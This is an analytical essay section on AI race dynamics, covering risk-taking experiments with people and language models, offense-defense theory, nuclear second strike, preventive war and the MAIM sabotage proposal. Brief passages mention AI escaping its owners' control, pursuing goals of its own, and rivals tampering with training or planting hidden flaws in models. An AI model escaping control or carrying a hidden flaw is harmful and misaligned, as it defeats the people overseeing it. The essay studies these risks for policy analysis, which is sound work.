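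A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the long race above (1 each if both played safe, 2 each if both played unsafe, and 0.6 and 2.4 if they differed). Each point was worth 2p. From the fifth round on, the race ended with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied players got 50 each.

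A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Players who tied for first faced the same risk, but a player who lost kept its round payoffs and faced none.

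To see what the rules reward, first suppose that each player must choose one kind of move for the whole race. Writing p for the maximum risk, the expected payoffs over nine rounds are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

If the rival plays safe, playing safe is at least as good as playing unsafe when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515. If the rival plays unsafe, playing unsafe is at least as good as playing safe when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921. Therefore, only unsafe play is stable when p is below 0.515, and only safe play is stable when p is above 0.921. Between these values both are stable, as in a stag hunt.

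Under the same payoffs, a player facing a maximum risk of 60 percent should play safe only if it is more than 68 percent sure that its rival will too. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough. One would therefore expect people to be much more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

These thresholds disappear when players can change their behaviour during the race. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move and then plays safe wins by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 instead of 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, playing safe throughout is no longer an equilibrium in any of the three groups.

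At 90 percent, the conditionally safe strategy is the only equilibrium among the four. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind, collects 16.6 points over nine rounds and never risks a setback. Its rival wins the prize but expects to keep only about 12 points. The conditionally safe player does better on average despite losing the race, but only because the winner's setback doesn't affect the loser.

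### What people did

After the first round, people played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they would compare 60 with 90 percent. They expected less unsafe play at 90 but found no significant difference. Their statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of roughly six percentage points either side of zero, so a small effect is possible, but the large effect that the two-strategy game suggests is very unlikely.

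The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results led them to revise their theory. Unsafe play was about 8 points more common in this group than in the 60 percent group, with an interval of roughly 2 to 15 points. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the groups took part at different times and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The calculation also treats two players in the same race as independent, although they influence each other. A regression that corrects for both problems finds no significant effect of the maximum risk.

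Willingness to gamble had no significant relationship with unsafe play either. To measure it, the experiment had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.0). A player who would otherwise have played unsafe 45 percent of the time would then do so about 66 percent of the time. In a different regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect is less than half as large and not quite statistically significant. Two strangers probably do influence each other, but it is uncertain how strongly one unsafe move provokes the next.

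The evidence about falling behind is even weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about 26 percent, with an interval from almost no reduction to 44 percent. The result is significant only if the regression includes each player's first move. At the 26 percent estimate, a player who plays unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead.

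For players who had just played unsafe, the estimates instead suggest more unsafe play when ahead. A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, because unsafe moves put players in front. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these findings are exploratory and do not establish causes. A direct test would be to give randomly chosen players a head start and see whether their rivals took more risks.

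### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the game: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the percentage of unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk. The table compares them with people after the first round and with the strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han would expect to spread if players reliably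 imitated success:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

None of these players followed the prediction closely. The Gemini models responded to risk in the expected direction, while GPT-5-nano played cautiously even when the risk was low. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, played unsafe in nearly every low-risk round and almost never in high-risk ones.

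Players with similar averages, such as GPT-5.4-nano and people, can still behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, and people played all eleven. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was its position in the race, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

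Instructions had a much larger effect than any of these. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes the instructions could therefore produce almost any result.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison. Some of those models are far more capable and might score much better.

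Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, although one might have expected it to from the evolutionary model. This is weak evidence against that model, because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

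With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When told to be willing to take risks, it played unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because a model that plays unsafe more often is more likely to be leading.

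### From the laboratory to governments and companies

At most, these experiments suggest that governments and companies may take more risks when their rivals do, even if they aren't especially inclined to gamble. The human experiment doesn't show that competition causes recklessness, because it had no comparison group without rivals. The language-model results are evidence of how particular systems act under particular instructions, and are a poor substitute for studying ministers or executives. The human participants had two minutes per move and £2 at stake, whereas a board risking its company has advisers, lawyers and months to think.

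Applying the six questions shows that the game is far from a race to AGI. The winner takes the whole final prize unless there is a tie, but the runner-up loses only that prize and keeps its earnings. The prize is money, and a leader cannot attack, sabotage or disarm its rival, so a player who falls behind has no reason to fear anything like military defeat. The experiments therefore can't show how a government would behave if it expected to be conquered.

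Players earn some points for intermediate steps, but not many. Two players who play unsafe for nine rounds earn 18 points each, compared with a prize of 100. The experiment therefore resembles a short race in the evolutionary model more than a long one, and it provides little evidence about an industry in which current products bring in most of the income.

In these experiments, an accident hurts only the player who took the risk, so they don't test how people act when a disaster would harm everyone. It is hard to guess whether people would be more careful in that case. They would have less reason to be careful for their own sake, since a reckless rival could ruin them anyway, but they might be reluctant to harm a stranger.

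The players know far more than real developers do. After each round they see both moves, both positions and the exact risk that each has built up, though they don't know when the race will end or what the rival will do next. Real companies can hide a skipped safety test for months, so a rival would find it harder to respond to their actual behaviour and could more easily react to a rumour instead.

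Players cannot talk, make promises or sign an agreement. They can only reward or punish each other through their next move, and they can no longer do so once the race ends. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments, to see whether any of them can stop one unsafe move from leading to another.

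## The nuclear comparison: can the winner disarm the loser?

The games and experiments so far represent defeat as a lost prize or a negative payoff. Whether coming second to AGI would mean being conquered depends on what weapons can do. Aschenbrenner claims that a large enough lead could make it possible to disarm even a nuclear power, and Fearon disputes this. Their disagreement is part of an older debate about when military technology favours the attacker.

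### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's trade and colonies. States that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up in an arms race, or even a war.

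Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its neighbour's offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Whether attack or defense has the advantage affects both arms races and crises. The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the figure is 50 cents and one state adds $100 million, its rival can restore its own security with $50 million, the first state replies with $25 million, and the increases soon become negligible. If the figure is $1.50, the replies are $150 million, $225 million and so on, without a natural limit. In a crisis, the weapons already exist, and the danger depends on whether a state gains by striking first. A state that would lose most of its bombers in a surprise attack has a reason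 to send them to strike at the first alarm, even if it would prefer peace.

Jervis combines his two variables into four possible worlds, each with a nuclear version:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look the same | Doubly dangerous. Example: vulnerable land-based missiles with several warheads each | A milder security dilemma. Example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
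| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that the other side can find | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that the other side cannot find |

A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, so the side that fires first has an advantage. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed.

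Jervis argues that nuclear weapons usually have the same effect as an advantage for defense, even though nobody can protect a city from a large nuclear attack, because an attacker expects to be destroyed in return. Both sides can be secure at once, and neither has to match every addition to the other's arsenal. Deterrence also reverses the usual meaning of offensive and defensive. Missiles aimed at cities are defensive, because a state could credibly threaten to fire them only in retaliation, while a shield over a state's own cities is offensive, because it would let that state attack and escape punishment.

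Most AI belongs in the top row of the table. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and an outsider looking at the data centre can't tell which the owner is doing. A few uses are easier to classify, such as a system for tracking a rival's missile submarines, which mainly helps a state considering a first strike.

Leaders act on their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense, and those beliefs may be wrong. In 1914, European governments thought whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they raced to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their own technology. Governments could misjudge AGI in the same way.

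A very strong advantage for attackers can be less harmful than an intermediate balance between offense and defense. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst at an intermediate balance, where deterrence takes a large army and any war is a large one. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. However, even a short war could be devastating if it involved nuclear weapons.

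### More spending can help either side

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the offense-defense balance need not be a fixed ratio, though people often describe it as one. If $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defenses, it doesn't follow that $6 million can just beat $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is of little use because the attacker can go around it, but doubling its length may stop the attack altogether.

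One of their models concerns software. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. With ten flaws in total, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Increasing the effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

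Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Suppose an army can attack at ten places, each with room for one division, and a defending division destroys two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. If each side has one division, the attacker meets only a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of its own gets through. If each side has three, 1.2 get through. If each has five, none do, because the defender has half a division at every place, enough to destroy a full attacking division.

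Better AI tools for finding flaws have much the same effect as more effort on both sides, so they may help hackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. Different automated tools might also tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect ambiguous. Their long-run result holds only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

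It also requires the two sides to make similar efforts, so a technology that favours defense between equals may not protect a state that has fallen behind in the race. If the leader's AI finds all ten flaws and the follower's finds three, the leader has seven ways into the follower's systems and the follower has none into the leader's.

Missile attacks are an exception to the pattern. If A missiles attack a warship that fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them, and each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, the number that get past the interceptors is on average

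A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If P is 0.9 and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, 10 of 100 missiles get through, or 100 of 1,000. To let only 10 of the 1,000 through, the ship would need 2,000 interceptors, 20 times as many as it used against 100 missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the air to close every gap, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. If the same holds for nuclear missiles, a state that depends on retaliation can build new missiles more easily than its rival can build defenses against them.

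### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics object that the offense-defense balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann respond in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining it as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's, much like the measure in the first section. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change with how much the defender spends, so a single figure for a whole era may be misleading. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) still asks whether a meaningful balance exists that affects the likelihood of war.

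Classifying weapons as offensive or defensive is also difficult. Jervis quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said that the answer depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this goes too far, since a fixed fort cannot invade anyone, but he accepts that many cases have no clear answer. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, he could not tell whether new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given defense the advantage.

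Experts couldn't agree on whether weapons that armies had just used favored offense or defense, so they can hardly settle this for weapons that AGI might invent. A more useful question is whether a leader in AGI could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The answer doesn't depend on the overall balance between offense and defense.

### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but this clear lead did not bring domination. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

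One reason is that the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. Two others, discussed in the first section, are that bombs alone might not have stopped the Soviet army and that the United States lacked the political will for a preventive war.

The fear of coming second soon returned with the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that one would make catastrophe "all but certain". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb first, so nobody found out whether the supporters' prediction was right.

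The American nuclear monopoly shows that being first with a powerful weapon is not enough by itself to disarm a rival. It is weaker evidence that a monopoly on AGI would be harmless. The supply of uranium and plutonium limited the number of bombs, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained AI as its computers allow. A democracy might also be more willing to disable a rival's forces by hacking than to bomb its cities. But the American monopoly lasted four years, much longer than the lead of months that some people fear, and an AGI that designed better weapons would still need factories to build them and soldiers to learn how to use them.

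### What it would take to end second strike

A state has a second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It can do this by putting missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving, so that no attacker can be sure of destroying them all.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side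 can win if it cares more about the outcome.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It claims that the first state to get AGI would have such a large advantage that mutual assured destruction would no longer deter anyone. But it assumes that AGI could prevent retaliation, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of a rival's warheads survive the leader's first strike and that the leader's defenses can stop each one with 99 percent reliability, independently of the others. The chance that none arrives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability it is about 82 percent. For a 99 percent chance of escaping unharmed, the leader would have to stop each warhead with about 99.995 percent reliability.

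An 82 percent chance of success may still be too low to justify an attack. If the attacker gains and loses nothing by holding back, attacking is worthwhile only if the harm from retaliation would be less than about 4.5 times the benefit of success. Most governments would probably consider the loss of even one large city worse than that.

Destroying warheads before launch also helps the attacker. If only 20 survive instead of 200, defenses with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one give an 82 percent chance that none arrives, the same as 99.9 percent reliable defenses give against 200. But an attacker cannot know in advance how reliable its defenses are. If it thinks they are equally likely to be 99.9 percent or 90 percent reliable, the chance that none of 200 warheads arrives falls to about 41 percent.

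This uncertainty is central to Fearon's argument. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. AGI could simulate the strike, but there would be no data to show whether the simulations were accurate. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that the defender can make the search as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

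A near-perfect missile shield would face similar problems. A rival could use more decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or it could avoid missiles altogether. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. In an emergency, a state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities before a war. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

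### Finding or disabling the weapons first

Fearon's argument applies best to a state that has arranged its forces well and has time to respond to new threats. The strongest objection is that AI might find or disable the weapons before the state can adapt. A system that combined satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted messages might track submarines and launchers that human analysts would miss. Hackers might also block the order to fire, which would stop every missile at once. The calculation above assumes that each warhead has a separate chance of getting through, so it would then greatly overstate the state's ability to retaliate.

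Fearon thinks the effects of hacking a command system would be temporary, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. That might take only hours if the attacker already knew where the weapons were. He recommends isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and using codes on paper. However, submarines and mobile launchers still need a way to receive orders. He admits he has no answer if AGI could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Spies already use blackmail, though brainwashing may be fanciful.

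The outcome depends partly on speed. Software can improve in weeks, while a new submarine takes years to build, which favours an attacker that can disarm its rival mainly by hacking. If the attacker also needs thousands of new sensors and missiles, it faces the same delays as the defender, and its rival may notice the preparations. A confident disarming strike on Russia therefore seems unlikely without a long lead and considerable secrecy. A country with a small arsenal and few submarines is more vulnerable.

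Even an imperfect threat to a state's second-strike capability could be dangerous. Fearon expects states to respond by building more weapons or changing how they deploy them, which brings its own risks. For instance, a government that worries about losing contact with its missiles might program them to need no further orders after launch. This makes retaliation more certain but a mistaken launch harder to stop.

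### A faster route through the dangerous years

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, compares the uncertain years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is even harder to observe than missiles, because progress lies in code, data and private computer clusters. Kreps therefore prefers fast development that rivals can follow through published tests and estimates of computing power. She also hopes governments could use AGI to predict how a crisis might escalate.

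Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt that last hope, since leaders would have no way to tell whether AGI's forecast of a nuclear crisis was better than their own. Openness could also push a laggard into taking more risks, as in some of the earlier models. Kreps acknowledges that an open state may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival works in secret.

Her argument also depends on her assumption that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even if governments do nothing to hurry it, but they will also have little time to protect their nuclear forces.

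### Evidence from current systems

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the strongest AI models could carry out attacks with many steps on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The models' abilities were also improving quickly. These results support the view that AI will make hacking faster and cheaper, but they are much weaker evidence about nuclear command systems, which are harder to reach than a practice network.

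Defenders use AI too. Developers have models search their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, which is the kind of automation that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss. It is still unclear whether such automation has helped attackers or defenders more, partly because a repair protects only the users who install it.

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defense on land, because better sensors and targeting would make attackers easier to hit as they cross open ground. He worries more about terrorism than about conquest. If AI let anyone create a deadly, infectious pathogen, somebody among eight billion people would probably release one, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would not deter a person with no territory to lose.

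The best experimental evidence on this danger is still limited. A randomized trial published in February 2026 found that AI gave novices no statistically significant help with laboratory work in biology. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It may also have missed a small benefit, and because it tested novices, it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

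### Where the comparison fails

A government can deter its enemies with a bomb it keeps locked away, but an AI system has to run to be useful, and running it creates the risk of losing control. Nuclear history shows how states can live for decades with weapons they don't use, which is a different problem from using a powerful AI safely every day.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could also widen the leader's advantage by speeding up further AI research. The American monopoly on the bomb didn't help American physicists with their next invention, and the Soviet Union could catch up at an ordinary pace.

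Finally, warheads cost money to keep and earn nothing. Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and a state with a secure second strike gains little by spending more. AI companies earn revenue from better models, so they have a reason to keep improving them even when their country is already safe. An agreement to limit AI would therefore cost both sides income, whereas limiting warheads saves them money.

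### The six questions, with nuclear weapons included

How much the winner gets depends on whether the runner-up can retaliate. If it can, it keeps its independence and the winner gains little by force. States without nuclear weapons have to rely on their own conventional defenses or on an ally's promise to defend them. The comparison is of almost no use for understanding markets, because there is no commercial market for nuclear weapons.

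A leader can disarm a nuclear rival only if it can prevent retaliation, and it cannot test this beforehand. It might still sabotage its rival's AI projects without disarming the rival.

Partial progress toward a disarming strike can be valuable, even though a half-built bomb is useless. If defenses stop each warhead with 99 percent probability, reducing the number of surviving warheads from 200 to 100 raises the chance that none gets through from 13 to 37 percent. A rival therefore has reason to respond long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

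The comparison helps little with accidents. A warhead that explodes by mistake mainly harms the people near it, unless it starts a war, whereas an AI that escaped control could threaten every state. Fearon's argument may reassure a government that fears a rival's AGI. But he takes no position on AI systems with goals of their own, so his argument would not reassure a government that fears losing control of its own AGI.

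Nuclear rivals need to know that they can retaliate against each other, without knowing where each other's weapons are. A country can reveal how many submarines it has while hiding their positions. AI makes this harder, because a state may not know how good its rival has become at finding its submarines, and the rival has little reason to reveal it.

Agreements are easiest when states can separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, and a similar treaty might ban the use of AI to track missile submarines or break into nuclear command systems. Jervis argued that anti-submarine research is difficult to give up because a state needs it to know whether its own submarines are safe. Navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping. A ban on AI for these purposes would be even harder to check because the same models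 have civilian uses.

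## Deterrence by sabotage: what a state does when it expects to lose

Nuclear weapons protect a state only while it can retaliate, so a government that expects to lose that ability has a reason to act before it does. In most models of the race, a side that is falling behind can only hurry, take less care or give up. A real government could also sabotage its rival's data centres or go to war.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

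Fearon, who doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, helped to explain this kind of attack in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when both would save the cost of a war by agreeing in advance to its likely outcome. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger may promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore launch a preventive attack, even if neither side has misjudged the other. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie many such wars.

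In a two-period version, two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed territory. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a war tomorrow with probability p + Δ, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on.

If the declining state attacks today, it expects 2(1 − p) minus its own cost of war. To prevent this, the rising state can hand over everything today. Tomorrow, however, it will concede only as much as it would lose by fighting, which leaves the declining state with 1 − (p + Δ) plus the rising state's cost of war. Even this deal, the best that the rising state would keep, is worth less than attacking when

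Δ > p + C,

where C is both sides' costs of war added together.

Suppose the rising state's current chance of winning, p, is 0.2 and war costs each side 0.1, so the threshold is 0.4. If that chance will jump to 0.9, the declining state expects 1.5 from attacking and at most 1.2 from peace. If it will rise only to 0.5, peace can be worth 1.6, more than attacking.

By this formula, evenly matched states would never fight, because no shift could be larger than 0.5 plus the costs. But the formula allows only one period after the shift, and getting everything today is generous compensation for one bad tomorrow. If the new balance of power lasts for N periods, the condition becomes

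Δ > (p + C)/N.

With N = 10 and the same costs, a shift of just over 7 percentage points is enough to start a war between equals. In these terms, Aschenbrenner's fear of being "permanently left behind" is a belief that N is very large.

The same shift in power is less dangerous if it happens in small steps. Suppose there are four periods, war costs each side 0.2, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30 to 90 percent. If the whole change comes after the first period, the declining state expects 2.6 from attacking at once and at most 1.5 from peace. If the chance rises by 20 points each period instead, attacking at once is still worth 2.6, but the rising state can offer the declining state a peace worth 2.7. It gives up the full 1 in the first period, 0.9 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. The rising state would never gain by breaking this bargain and fighting.

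Part of the improvement comes from the declining state staying strong for longer. Small steps also don't guarantee peace when the future is long. With thirty periods after the first step instead of three, any first step above about 2.3 points would lead to war. Gradual progress is reassuring only if each step is small compared with what the rising state can hand over before the next one.

Nuclear weapons raise C, the cost of war. If war cost each side five periods of income, no shift could justify a war between equals, even at N = 10. A nuclear-armed state that fears a rival's AGI therefore has good reason to look for a less destructive option than war.

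### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes sabotage as the alternative. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. A rival that keeps control of a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger, so other states have a reason to stop the project in either case.

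The responses form a ladder:

- Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training process, so that the finished model performs badly.
- Open cyberattacks disable the power or cooling of data centres.
- Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centres.
- The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They compare the covert steps to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They also think a state couldn't escape the threat by burying its data centres, because this would add years and great expense and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

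"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states are already in a situation of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but also recommends making it more stable. Rivals should understand the escalation ladder, so that a cyberattack doesn't lead straight to war. They should be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections. They also need to stay able to sabotage each other's projects, and should build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

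"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI is often offense-dominant. Its main examples are engineered pathogens, which spread faster than vaccines, and cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure whose operators are slow to patch their software. MAIM depends on offense dominance in two ways. Sabotaging an AI project must be easier than protecting it, or the threat will not deter anyone. The finished AI must also let its owner overwhelm other states, or they have little reason to risk sabotaging it.

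Either condition can hold without the other. Missiles can wreck a data centre even if AI never makes it possible to find a nuclear submarine, and in that case sabotage is easy but hardly worth a war. Conversely, the leading state's AI might learn to find and repair the flaws in its own computers shortly before it became able to disarm a rival. Hacking would then stop working when the rival needed it most, leaving only more violent options.

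### How likely is it to work?

A rough calculation shows what a threatened state has to weigh. Let H be the harm it would suffer from domination, b its estimate of the chance that the rival's project will lead there, and s the chance that sabotage would stop the project. Let K be the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

b × s × H > K.

With H = 100, s = 0.6 and K = 20, the state should act if b is above one third. If sabotage carries a one-in-ten chance of a war that would cause a loss of 500, K rises to at least 50, and b would have to be above 83 percent.

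The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, employs one of the few analysts to put probabilities on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and gives these estimates:

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
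| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that such pressures slow AI by six months or more. By his definitions, a delay of that length requires only the first two premises, so the figure should be at least 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. It also leaves out successful deterrence, in which the United States never bids for dominance because it expects sabotage. Delaney mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate its probability.

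Russia may be better placed than China to carry out sabotage. Delaney notes that Russia has more reason to attack, since it can't compete in AI by other means. It would also lose less if others sabotaged its projects in return, so the threat would hardly be mutual.

### Objections and replies

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks that superintelligence will come in many small steps and that no single step will let a state dominate the rest. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that progress will be uneven, with large gains in some fields and few in others. A rival would then have no clear moment to act. The leader could exploit this with salami tactics, enlarging its data centres a little at a time so that no single expansion seems worth a crisis.

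The calculation above shows why this might succeed. If an expansion raises the chance of domination by 5 percentage points, stopping it is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, far less than the 20 the government would lose by acting. Yet twenty such expansions would make domination certain. A sensible government would judge the programme as a whole and act once the accumulated chance passed one third. But it would have to estimate that chance from incomplete intelligence, and its advisers could always argue for waiting another month.

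Delaney collects two replies. A vague threat can still deter, as NATO's does when Russian pilots approach its airspace without knowing exactly what would get them shot down. A saboteur can also begin with small attacks, which show where its limits are and leave time to negotiate. Both replies are reasonable if progress takes years, but weaker if AI systems begin to improve their successors within months, which is when a rival would have most to fear.

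Another objection is that a state can hide its project, spread it over many sites or protect it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Summarising their criticisms, Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders can answer that the computing power for the most advanced models is in far fewer places, and that a saboteur needn't destroy them all. It might even be enough for China to claim that it had planted a hidden flaw in an American model, because the United States might then be unable to trust the model with its weapons.

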